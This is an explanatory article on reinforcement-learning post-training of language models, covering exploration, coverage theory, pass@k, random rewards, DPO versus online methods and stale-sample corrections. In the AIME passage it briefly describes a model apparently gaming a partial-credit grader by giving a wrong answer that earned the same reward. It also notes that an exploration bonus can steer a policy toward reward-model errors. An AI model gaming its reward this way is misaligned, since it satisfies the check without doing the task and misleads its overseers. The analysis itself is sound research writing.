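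Exploration is hard when almost no attempt earns any reward, which can happen even when training starts from a pretrained model. A random start doesn't always cause this problem. CartPole, for example, gives a reward for every step the pole stays up, so even a policy that pushes at random has better and worse attempts to learn from.

Most RLHF and RLVR systems explore passively. They sample responses from the current model, rely on the randomness of sampling to make them differ, and reinforce the better ones. If a good response has probability p, the chance of seeing at least one in n samples is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With eight samples, that is about 25% if p is 3.5% and about 4% if p is 0.5%.

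Rare successes also make learning slow to start. If a single log-odds parameter controls whether the model succeeds, and success earns a reward of 1, the expected REINFORCE gradient is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. This is 0.005 at p = 0.5%, 0.034 at 3.5% and 0.25 at 50%. Performance can therefore barely improve for a long time and then rise quickly.

### Teaching a model a sentence it rarely writes

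Clay and colleagues used the film quote to test how much the starting probability matters. A response earned a reward only if it contained the exact quote, with a deduction for extra text, so this was RLVR on a toy task. They also made a second version of each model by fine-tuning it on a set of quotes in which one example in five was the target. The table shows how often each model produced the quote:

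| Model | Original model | After RL | Fine-tuned on the quote | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |

Qwen2-7B made little progress for about 40 steps and then improved rapidly. Qwen3-8B, the largest model, learned nothing because it never produced the quote. The models differ in many ways, so the best evidence comes from comparing the two versions of each model. Fine-tuning took Qwen3-8B from complete failure to complete success. In a third version, the researchers trained each model against the quote until the model stopped producing it, and RL never brought the quote back.

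They then replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one based on how many single-character edits separated a response from the quote. This raised Qwen3-1.7B's final rate from 10% to 48.8% and Qwen2-1.5B's from 0.7% to 7%, but Qwen3-8B stayed at zero.

A second experiment used one problem from the 2025 AIME, which asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The equation factors into two lines with 67 and 51 solutions, and both include (0, 0), so the answer is 117. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially solved the problem 3.9% of the time. Training that rewarded only the correct answer raised this to 10.2%. Training that also gave partial credit for five steps of the solution, graded by a larger model, raised it to 92.2%.

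Clay and colleagues conclude that a dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the starting model almost never produces, but their results support a weaker claim. Even a success rate of 3.9% gives a 27% chance of at least one success in eight samples, and when the measured starting rate was zero, the dense reward also failed. One model, trained against the AIME answer, raised its average reward to about 0.6 without ever answering correctly. They take this as a sign that it was relearning the intermediate steps. But the reward also gave exactly 0.6 for the answer 118, which counts (0, 0) twice, so the model may have just learned to give that answer.

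These tests cover only one quoted sentence and one AIME maths problem, and the researchers could design the partial credit around a solution they already knew. The starting probability also doesn't fully explain the results, because all-or-nothing rewards took the quote from 3.5% to nearly 100% but the AIME problem only from 3.9% to about 10%.

### Coverage

Foster and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of coverage, which compares the best KL-penalised policy with the reference policy. Their coefficient is the largest ratio over all prompts and responses:

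C = max π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

A large coefficient C means poor coverage. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the best response started at 10%, and the coefficient is 3.7 at β = 1 and 9.6 at β = 0.25. It cannot exceed 10 in that example, because the best response's probability can rise from 10% to at most 100%. If the best response had started at one in a million, the coefficient could approach a million. The coefficient is roughly the number of responses a developer must draw from the reference policy to get a very good one.

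Poor coverage can make passive exploration extremely slow. Online DPO, for example, trains on the preference pairs collected so far, samples two new responses from the current policy, has someone compare them, and repeats. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this can fail even when there are only two possible responses. For any small β, they construct a reference policy for which online DPO has a fixed chance of staying well below the optimum for as many as

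½ e^(1/(8β))

rounds. That is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 and 36 billion at β = 0.005. The result describes a worst case, in which the reference policy almost never gives the better response. Sampling from the current model doesn't help there, because the current model almost never gives it either.

Their remedy, XPO, adds one term to the loss that online DPO minimises:

α Σ log π(ỹ_i|x_i)

Each ỹ_i is a response sampled from the reference policy, and α sets the strength of the term. Minimising this term makes the reference policy's typical responses less likely, which leaves more probability for unusual ones. The DPO part of the loss still fits the preferences collected so far.

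RL theorists call this approach optimism in the face of uncertainty. In the DPO derivation, a response's reward minus β times its log-ratio equals V(x), the best penalised reward available for the prompt. Lowering the probability of a familiar response without changing its reward implies a higher V(x), so the policy behaves as if better responses exist that it hasn't tried. It can then find any that do exist, and the next comparisons correct the overestimate of V(x) if there are none.

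With this term, the number of comparisons needed no longer has to grow with the reference policy's coverage coefficient. In the simplified setting that Foster and colleagues study, it grows no faster than d²/ε², where d is the number of adjustable parameters and ε is the allowed error.

XPO needs fewer labels but still needs coverage, because it has to generate the good response. Foster and colleagues prove that, unless an algorithm collects rewards for a large share of all possible responses, the number of samples it must generate grows with C, up to a limit exponential in 1/β. In their proof, one good response is hidden among many. An algorithm can keep sampling from the reference policy until the response appears, or it can keep guessing new parameters until one of the resulting policies produces it, which takes even longer when there are many parameters.

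They also describe an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that comes close to this limit while using few labels. It generates many responses from the reference policy but requests rewards only for pairs that differ enough from those it has already labelled. By contrast, they show that methods like XPO, which change only the training objective, can't guarantee both few labels and a reasonable amount of computation.

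These theorems assume that the policy adjusts a fixed set of features, much as if training changed only a network's last layer. They show which resource training needs more of when coverage is poor, but they can't be used to predict how many samples a real model needs.

### Measured gains from exploration bonuses

Xie and colleagues also tried XPO on a real model. They trained Llama-3-8B for three rounds, with a learned preference model in place of human raters, and compared the result with the same procedure without the extra term. The table shows win rates on two chat benchmarks:

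| | AlpacaEval 2, online DPO | AlpacaEval 2, XPO | Arena-Hard, online DPO | Arena-Hard, XPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| Round 1 | 23.3% | 22.1% | 19.2% | 18.7% |
| Round 2 | 23.7% | 24.7% | 20.1% | 23.2% |
| Round 3 | 27.3% | 29.4% | 24.9% | 27.2% |

By the end, the bonus adds about 2 points to the win rate. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can move win rates by 3 or 4 points, so the gain may be noise. Passive exploration alone accounts for most of the improvement over the starting model.

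They also evaluated a model that another team had trained by a simpler method. That method sampled eight responses per prompt, four times as many, and compared the best with the worst. The model scored 31.7% on AlpacaEval 2, above XPO, but only 23.1% on Arena-Hard. On this evidence, a developer who can generate more samples may not need an exploration bonus.

Li, Oh and Li (2025) argue in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that some exploration bonuses don't encourage exploration. Two earlier methods train the reward model both to fit the preferences and to maximise the highest penalised reward a policy can achieve. But the reward model can raise that maximum by adding the same constant to every score for a prompt, which changes neither the fit nor the best policy. XPO's term avoids this flaw because it directly lowers the probability of common responses.

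Li and colleagues propose a bonus that depends explicitly on how rare a response is under the reference policy. They report that their variants generally beat iterative DPO and that the best one also beats XPO, while sampling more responses that the reference policy rarely gives. Theoretical work on such bonuses continues, for example in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), but there is still little evidence that they produce large gains in preference training.

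### Whether RL adds abilities or makes existing ones likelier

If a model learns only from its own samples, RL might just make its existing good answers more common. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single problem with success rate p, the expected pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

In a made-up example, a model has success rates of 30% and 2% on two problems, and RL changes them to 90% and 0.1%:

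| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

The trained model is much better if it gets one attempt and much worse if it gets 256.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used six maths benchmarks to compare Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They also tested code and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each (k = 1), but the original models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

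The base model's correct answers could be lucky guesses reached by faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues checked its reasoning by hand. Of 25 school-level GSM8K problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one correct chain of reasoning, as did 5 of 6 AIME problems, leaving out one ambiguous case. They also found that the base model already gave reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. They concluded that current RLVR makes sampling more efficient but doesn't add reasoning ability, whereas training on a stronger model's answers can.

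Nvidia's ProRL project reached a different conclusion in 2025 after training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer on a wider range of tasks. Its developers reported that on some tasks the base model failed however many times they sampled it, while the trained model succeeded every time. Most of these tasks were unfamiliar to the base model, so RL had more room to improve performance than on standard maths problems.

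The two findings are compatible, because average pass@k combines the problems a model becomes able to solve with those it can no longer solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) counts them separately. After each pass through the training data, it retests the problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. RLVR made a meaningful fraction of them solvable, but as training continued, losses on other problems offset more and more of these gains. When updates came only from problems with no successes in eight initial attempts, pass@256 on hard benchmarks rose above the base model's.

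Failing all 256 attempts doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, though. A model with a true success rate of 0.2% will fail all 256 about 60% of the time. A second batch of 256 would then include a success about 40% of the time without any training. Some of the newly solvable problems may be cases like this, and the only way to find out how many is to sample the untrained model again.

The losses also matter in practice, because developers who can check answers automatically often sample many times and keep one that passes, which helps most on problems a model solves only occasionally. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tests a method for preserving the model's ability to solve such problems during RLVR. Most of the method's advantage came from keeping solutions the base model could already find, though the evidence covers one model family and two maths benchmarks.

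### What counts as a new ability

Even a clear gain at large k can come from making existing skills more reliable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 27,000 attempts. If RL on easier problems raises the success rate per step to 90% without teaching the model any new kind of step, it will solve the long problem 12% of the time.

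In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) looked for new kinds of reasoning in a setting where they controlled what the model had seen. They invented an arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols, and taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to solve two types of problem. The first suits working forwards, because the model applies a series of operations to a known number. The second suits working backwards, because the model gets the result and has to find the starting number.

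During supervised fine-tuning, some models were trained only on forward solutions, some only on backward ones, and some on both, assigned at random. All initially solved about 80% of problems with two to five steps. The researchers then ran GRPO on problems with six to nine steps, rewarding only correct final answers. The forward-only models levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only models at about 50%, and both made almost no progress on the type of problem that didn't suit their method. The models trained on both methods reached at least 95%, mainly by learning which one to use.

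RL also made the existing methods more accurate on longer problems, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new method emerge. This is good evidence that RLVR doesn't readily produce a strategy the starting model lacks, even a fairly simple one. The experiment doesn't show that this is impossible, because it used a small model, 1,024 training prompts and at most 1,000 steps, with a KL penalty that kept the policy near its starting point.

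Some evidence from inside the networks supports the other side. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features whose link to reasoning was statistically indistinguishable from zero early in RLVR and clearly positive by the end. It interprets them as reasoning behaviour built from scratch. But the link may have existed early on and been too weak to detect, and a new internal feature isn't necessarily a new ability to solve problems.

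Classical RL shows that the learning rule itself doesn't rule out new abilities. Yue and colleagues mention Atari and Go, where agents discovered strategies that nobody had given them. Go programs had the advantage of being able to play against themselves. A program wins about half its games against an equal opponent, so its reward remains informative as it improves. A fixed set of maths problems doesn't get harder as the model improves, so the model soon masters the easy ones and may never solve the hardest.

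### Improvement from random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen models got better at maths even when training gave rewards at random or for incorrect answers. This seemed to suggest that the reward hardly mattered. A random reward contains no information about the answer, so its expected REINFORCE gradient is zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient.

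Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100 maths prompts again improved its maths scores. Training the model on 10,000 varied chat prompts barely raised its score on one maths benchmark and lowered its score on another.

OLMo 3, which lacks Qwen's strong bias towards correct maths answers, got worse in both cases. During training on 10,000 mixed prompts, its scores in maths, general knowledge and instruction following collapsed after about 400 steps. During training on 100 maths prompts, its GSM8K score fell from 86% to about 32%, while the other two scores dropped by only 2 or 3 points.

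Clay and colleagues explain that random rewards on a narrow set of prompts make a model more likely to give the answers it already tends to give. This helps if those answers are correct and hurts if they aren't. They suggest that likely answers benefit because they come up more often and so receive more rewards by chance, but that can't be the whole explanation, since likely answers also receive more below-average rewards by chance, and the two effects cancel in the expected gradient.

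The clipping rule in PPO and GRPO could be the source of the missing bias. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% stops receiving upward updates once it reaches 1.2%, but a token at 90% never reaches its upper limit because its probability can't rise by more than 11%. Clipping therefore limits increases for rare tokens but not for common ones. It can have this effect only if the program takes several gradient steps on each batch.

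*Mirage or Method?* finds the same dependence on the starting model across a range of models and tasks. It measures how well a model suits a task by its pass@k before training. Random rewards and training on a single example improved performance mainly when that score was already high, while correct rewards worked more widely. The random-reward results therefore show that some benchmarks mostly test whether a model uses an ability it already has. They give no reason to expect that random rewards can teach a new one.

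### When exploration can be ignored

Developers usually don't need deliberate exploration when they use RLHF to improve style or general helpfulness. A fine-tuned model already gives both warm and blunt answers to the user who is panicking about a presentation. If the two kinds are equally likely, eight samples will include both more than 99% of the time, and the reward model can then score one kind above the other.

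An exploration bonus can do harm in RLHF because it steers the policy towards unusual responses, and a reward model is least reliable on responses unlike its training data. XPO's guarantee assumes that someone labels the new responses and that the labels reflect the true reward. If a developer adds a bonus but freezes the reward model, the policy may just find the reward model's errors sooner.

On hard problems, however, useful samples can be too rare to find. Having a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 84 samples at a success rate of 3.5%, 600 at 0.5% and 3 million at one in a million. Sampling more is feasible in the first case and perhaps the second. At much lower rates, it is usually more practical to raise the starting success rate with supervised examples, as Clay and colleagues did for Qwen3-8B and the film quote.

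Supervised examples have to come from a person or another model that can already produce a good response. When neither can, as with an unsolved maths problem, the model being trained has to search for one. Rewarding partial progress and gradually increasing the difficulty can make the search easier, but both still require the model to succeed at some intermediate step or easier problem.

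## Whether the model must learn from its own fresh samples

The REINFORCE formula averages over responses from the current model, and every update changes that model, so following the formula strictly requires new responses for each update. Developers can save time by training on responses from an earlier version of the model instead. The original form of DPO doesn't sample responses during training.

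| Data | Source of the responses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully on-policy | The current model, for every update | REINFORCE with one update per batch |
| Stale | An earlier version of the same model | The later steps that PPO takes on one batch |
| Fixed | A dataset collected before training, often from other models | DPO on a public preference dataset |

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, separate two distinctions that are easy to confuse. "On-policy" and "off-policy" describe whether the responses came from the current model or another source. "Online" and "offline" describe whether the developer keeps collecting data during training. A dataset sampled from the starting model before training is therefore offline, but on-policy for the first update.

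### Why classical RL wants fresh samples

An agent that changes its behaviour reaches situations that its old data don't contain. A car trained only on recordings of a careful driver has no examples of recovering from a skid, so one mistake can put it in a situation it can't handle. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, doubt that this argument for fresh samples applies to language models, because a model normally can't delete a token it has written. But a model that reasons at length can write a correction, and it can learn to do so from its own mistakes.

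The other reason is that old responses can give very noisy estimates. Importance sampling estimates an average over new responses by weighting each old one by π(y|x)/q(y|x), where π is the new model and q is the model that wrote the response. The estimate is correct on average, but the weights become very uneven as responses get longer. Suppose the old model chose between two tokens with equal probability at every step, and the new model chooses one with probability 55% and the other with 45%. Each token multiplies the weight by 1.1 or 0.9, so the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.01 per token. After 100 tokens it is 2.7, and 100 old responses give about as precise an estimate as 37 fresh ones. After 1,000 tokens it is about 21,000, so a developer would need about that many old responses to match one fresh one.

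Classical RL also has methods that can reuse old data, such as Q-learning with a store of past experience, but even these perform worse when the learner never acts for itself. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which two agents learned from the same stream of data with the same loss. The agent that chose the actions did better than the one that only watched.

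RLHF seemed likely to escape these problems because, with single responses, every policy receives the same prompts, and the KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. In its original experiments in 2023, DPO matched or beat PPO without any sampling, which suggested that fresh responses were unnecessary. Developers of open models widely adopted DPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) noted that DPO often had the best results on academic benchmarks, yet ChatGPT and Claude used PPO.

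### The comparisons of 2024

Tang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran the most controlled of the early comparisons. They used four preference datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. As in the over-optimisation experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, a large preference model with 11 billion parameters relabelled all the data and served as the truth. The offline policy, with 770 million parameters, trained directly on those labels. For the online policy, a second preference model first learned from the same labels, and then judged pairs of responses that the policy wrote during training. Both policies used the same loss, a relative of DPO called IPO:

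( β h − ½ )², where h = log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) )

At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally won more comparisons, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The gap was largest for summaries and helpfulness. The online policies did better even though the researchers tuned only the offline runs. Both kinds of training eventually over-optimised, so performance declined after its peak even with fresh samples.

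Tang and colleagues tested whether the online policy did better simply because it saw a wider range of responses. They saved every response from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. In the original order, this repeats the online run exactly. In a random order, the policy mostly did little better than with ordinary offline training, although on the chat dataset it came close to the online result. Slight shuffling did no harm. So the responses had to come from a policy similar to the one being trained, but not necessarily from its latest version.

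This finding depends on the loss and the size of the model. When the policy only imitated the better response of each pair, shuffled data worked about as well as online training. The gap between shuffled and online data narrowed on two of three tasks as policies grew, up to 11 billion parameters. The gap between ordinary offline data and online data narrowed more slowly.

High-quality responses didn't help much either if they came from a model other than the one being trained. Tang and colleagues trained a policy offline on pairs of responses written by a finished online policy. These responses were much better than the original data, but the offline policy barely improved on its starting point. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model.

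Another measurement indicates how offline training goes wrong. The offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly when used as classifiers, while the online policies stayed below 50%, yet the online policies wrote better responses. All the policies became less likely to produce the dataset's winning responses, the offline ones most. A loss that depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the winning and losing responses can improve even when both become less likely, as long as the losing response's log-probability drops further.

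The lost probability has to go somewhere. Suppose the reference policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the dataset contains one comparison, in which A beats B. Here are two policies with exactly the same DPO loss, because each makes A seven times as likely as B:

| Policy | A | B | C | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
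| Second | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Nobody has judged C, and it may be terrible. DPO never evaluates it, but an online method would sample it from the second policy 84% of the time, so the reward model would score it and the KL penalty would count against it.

Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under ideal optimisation, every policy that PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but so do other policies, including one that gives 90% of its probability to a response the reference policy never produces. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a policy. If each response had its own adjustable number, gradient descent from the reference policy in my table would make C less likely.

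But in a neural network the responses share weights, so training on A and B also changes C. Xu and colleagues saw this in a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, where DPO raised the probability of one unjudged response from 0.11 to 0.23. Their reward model made similar errors, but the KL penalty kept PPO from following them.

"Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?" reports that PPO always beat DPO in its larger experiments, on dialogue and programming. The improvement it highlights on competition programming problems, from 16.4% to 22.4%, is over DeepMind's AlphaCode, not DPO. PPO also differs from DPO in much more than where its responses come from, so these results can't show how much fresh sampling helps.

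Swamy and colleagues summarise explanations from two other 2024 papers. Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs a preference dataset with better coverage than online methods need, because without it DPO can't keep the policy near the reference. The example with C shows why. A KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, and DPO doesn't sample any. Tajwar and colleagues argued that online methods help most when the responses with the highest learned reward lie outside the preference data. Tang and colleagues note that online training may bring no clear gain if the dataset already contains the best responses.

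### When online and offline training coincide

Swamy and colleagues start by asking why sampling fresh responses would help in RLHF. A reward model labels those responses, and all its information about human preferences comes from the original dataset, so the new labels can't add any. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory that processing data can lose information about its source but never add any. In principle, a developer could even compute the best policy for a given reward model without drawing any samples.

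The puzzle arises only with a learned reward. In RLVR, an automatic check on a new response provides a fact that wasn't in the training data, just as the result of a game of Go does.

They turn the puzzle into a theorem. Take the simplest case, with no reference policy, β = 1 and a bonus for entropy. Any policy π can serve as a reward model if we define a response's reward as its log-probability:

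r_π(x, y) = log π(y|x)

Now suppose the reward models a developer can choose from are exactly the functions of this form. Offline training looks for the policy whose r_π best fits the preferences. Online training first looks for the reward model that best fits them. Both minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so, if the minimum is unique, both find the same function, r̂ = log π̂. The RL stage then looks for the best policy under r̂, which is proportional to

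e^(r̂(x, y)) = π̂(y|x)

The exponentiated rewards already sum to 1, so RL returns the policy that offline training found directly. For example, if π̂ gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are the logarithms of those numbers, and exponentiating the rewards gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 again.

By the same argument, RLHF and DPO produce the same policy when there is a reference policy and the model can represent the optimal policies. The result holds for any amount of preference data and any coverage. It doesn't contradict Song and colleagues' theorem, though it seems to, because it assumes that both methods reach the same unique minimum. In the example with C, many policies fit the data equally well, so the two methods can produce different ones.

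A related theorem covers SPIN, a method that treats a human-written answer as the preferred response and the model's own sample as the rejected one. With a linear loss, the model's own samples contribute E[∇log π(y|x)] to the expected gradient, up to sign. This term is zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected policy gradient, so SPIN makes the same expected update as supervised fine-tuning.

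### The same optimiser on different responses

In theory, then, the two methods should have tied, and Swamy and colleagues designed an experiment to match the theory's assumptions as closely as possible. They trained Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts from the TL;DR dataset. The policy and the reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, had almost the same architecture and learned from the same set of about 93,000 preference pairs. They used DPO as the optimiser in both arms, with identical settings.

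The offline arm trained on the human preference pairs. In the online arm, the starting policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new preference pair. With GPT-4o as judge, online training won by about 10 to 12 points, and the gap stayed about the same with only part of the preference data. The comparison used 600 test prompts and three training seeds, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

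The online and offline policies took the same number of gradient steps, so extra training doesn't explain the gap. Following offline training with an online round improved the policy further without new human labels, and worked better than a second pass through the human data. The online policies also scored better on the training objective itself, so their advantage wasn't limited to GPT-4o's evaluations.

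The training is "online" only in a weak sense, because the program saved computation by generating all the summaries once before training, rather than continuously during it. With batches of 128, the policy trained for more than 700 steps on responses from its starting version. The experiment therefore compares a policy's own earlier responses with responses from other sources, and doesn't test whether responses must be fresh at every step.

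### The explanations that Swamy and colleagues tested

They considered several explanations for the gap and looked for evidence against each one.

Tang and colleagues concluded that on-policy responses are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain how they help, since the labels contain no new information. They tested whether the extra responses make it easier to find a good policy, as filling in redundant squares makes a Sudoku easier. Adding prompts from the fine-tuning data nearly tripled the online training set but hardly changed the win rate.

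They also doubt that poor regularisation explains the whole gap. Adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO reduces the gap without closing it, and SimPO performs well with no reference policy at all. They also argue that both arms of their experiment use the same regulariser, but this argument is weaker because DPO's regulariser acts only on the responses in its training data, which differed between the arms.

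Another possible explanation is that reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. To test this, the researchers built a narrow dataset using only summaries from the starting policy, with GPT-4o picking the winners. Offline training on this dataset roughly matched an online round from the same starting policy. An online round after offline training still improved results further, which counts against this explanation.

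The first result deserves more attention than they give it. When the fixed dataset came from the starting policy, the online advantage in the first round disappeared. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that offline data work best when they come from a policy close to the starting one, and it suggests that much of the original gap came from training on other models' summaries.

Reward models may also generalise better than policies. Swamy and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model with a policy used as a reward model through its log-probabilities. The ordinary reward model predicted held-out preferences better, and DPO's implied reward did worst. The ranking was the same when each model picked the best of many new responses. This helps explain why online training works better, but not why two networks with the same starting weights and data should generalise differently.

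### Judging is easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues explain this by arguing that a good judge can be simpler than a good writer. Judging a route through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit and doesn't pass through a wall, while producing one requires knowing the right direction at every junction. They call this difference a generation-verification gap, and computer scientists believe that many problems have one.

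Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data than complicated ones. If the true reward is simple, a reward model can learn it from a limited number of comparisons, and RL can then derive the policy from it. Offline training has to learn the policy, which is more complicated, directly from the same comparisons. A second theorem shows that, under further assumptions, RLHF with a simple reward model is equivalent to offline training restricted to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. No one knows how to impose that restriction directly, so in practice developers learn the reward and run RL.

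This also explains how the equivalence theorem can be true and still fail in practice. DPO's implied reward is more like a Q-function, because at every token it has to encode what will follow. Converting a Q-function into a policy takes only an exponential and a normalisation, but deriving either from a reward requires solving an RL problem. The Q-function is therefore much harder to learn than the reward, even though the two contain the same information.

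The supporting evidence is indirect. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best summaries about as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better. This suggests that judging summaries doesn't require a large network.

Swamy and colleagues then tried to remove the gap in difficulty between judging and writing, expecting the online advantage to disappear. They first made writing easier by asking for two-word summaries, with GPT-4o supplying the preferences. An online round after offline training raised the win rate by only about 1 point. Next they made judging harder by rewarding summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words match a particular human-written summary in the same order. A perfect judge would have to know that summary for every post, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Online training brought no improvement. The policy hadn't reached its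 limit, because a second pass of offline training helped slightly.

Both results match the prediction, but they could have other explanations. The program drew its 25 samples at a temperature of 0.1, which strongly favours the most likely tokens. Many of the two-word summaries may therefore have been nearly identical, which would leave little difference between the best and the worst. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model may have been inaccurate, which would make online training useless however hard the writing was. Nobody measured the complexity of the rewards or the policies directly.

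The explanation also implies that the online advantage would vanish with unlimited preference data, but it stayed roughly constant at every data size tested. Swamy and colleagues reply that the dataset is probably still far too small. They claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others, which is suitably cautious for results from one model family and mostly one task.

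### How much staleness is tolerable

A developer who uses the model's own responses still has to decide how often to replace them. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and copied the newest weights to the response generator every 1, 5, 10 or 100 updates. They also ran an offline arm, which Swamy and colleagues would have called online, where the generator's weights were never refreshed and all responses came from the starting model.

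The maths runs used an automatic check of the answer (RLVR). The chat runs used a learned reward model, as in RLHF. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length:

| Training | Weights refreshed | Maths, RLVR | Chat, learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 updates | 58.9% | – |
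| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 5 updates | – | 78.7% |
| Online DPO | Every update | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | Every update | 58.1% | 75.2% |

On maths, refreshing the responses every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them at every update, and both beat offline training by about 5 points. On chat, the offline runs fell much further behind. The offline responses also came from the model itself, so these gaps show the benefit of replacing responses as the model changes.

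The chat runs were more sensitive to staleness. Lanchantin and colleagues found that refreshing every 100 updates was too unstable with their settings, though it would also have meant about three passes through the 1,000 training prompts between refreshes. On Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as judge, DPO scored 43.0% when refreshed every 10 updates and 50.4% when fully online. The study covers one starting model, and it ran GRPO only with fresh responses, so it doesn't show how GRPO performs with old ones.

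Asynchronous training allows stale responses in order to save time: some processors keep generating responses while others train on finished ones. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides the resulting delay into the updates made while a response is being written and those made while it waits in a queue. If the model updates three times during writing and twice during the wait, the response is five updates old. A strict limit on age keeps the data fresh but can leave processors idle.

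Old responses can have a lower pass rate because they tend to come from harder problems. These problems need longer responses, which are more likely to be unfinished when an update arrives. In one system, *DORA* (2026) measured a pass rate of 58.9% for fresh responses and 55.6% for those one update old, but the difference disappeared among problems of equal difficulty. This shows that slightly stale responses are no less accurate, though they can still give a misleading gradient.

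Longer delays hurt training unless the algorithm corrects for them. *GAC* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on reasoning tasks, using responses generated 16 updates earlier. With GAC's correction, the model averaged 53.7% on seven benchmarks, compared with 53.8% when trained without delay. Other methods designed for stale data scored 4 to 5 points lower. With a delay of 32 updates, ordinary GRPO collapsed.

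Pan (2026), in *Probe the Harness*, tested a simpler correction on school-level maths, again with an automatic check. Each token's contribution is multiplied by

min( π(y_t|s_t) / q(y_t|s_t), 2 )

where q is the model that wrote the response. A token that the current model would hardly ever write then counts for little, and the cap keeps any token from counting too much. The table shows the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after 100 updates, for three orderings of the training data:

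| Weights refreshed | GRPO without correction | With capped weights |
|---|---|---|
| Every 64 updates | 74.3%, 77.8%, 77.7% | 76.3%, 78.5%, 80.8% |
| Every 96 updates | 11.4%, 28.0%, 9.9% | 76.4%, 78.1%, 78.5% |

With an interval of 96, almost the whole run used responses from the starting model. The uncorrected runs reached 73% to 74% and then collapsed, while the corrected ones remained stable. Pan didn't include a run with fresh responses at every update, so the table can't show whether the corrected runs did worse than that run would have. The table also covers only a small model and a short run.

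Pan's first version of this comparison was misleading because PPO's clipping rule never took effect. The program compared the current model with a copy of itself instead of the model that had written the responses, so the ratio was always 1. Clipping that rarely takes effect is harmless when responses are nearly fresh, as in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, but here the error hid a large mismatch between the current model and the one that had written the responses. In a second program, a queue supplied the first batch for training 33 times, and the capped weights appeared to fail completely. They worked when every update used a new batch. Results on stale data can therefore depend as much on implementation details as on the algorithm.

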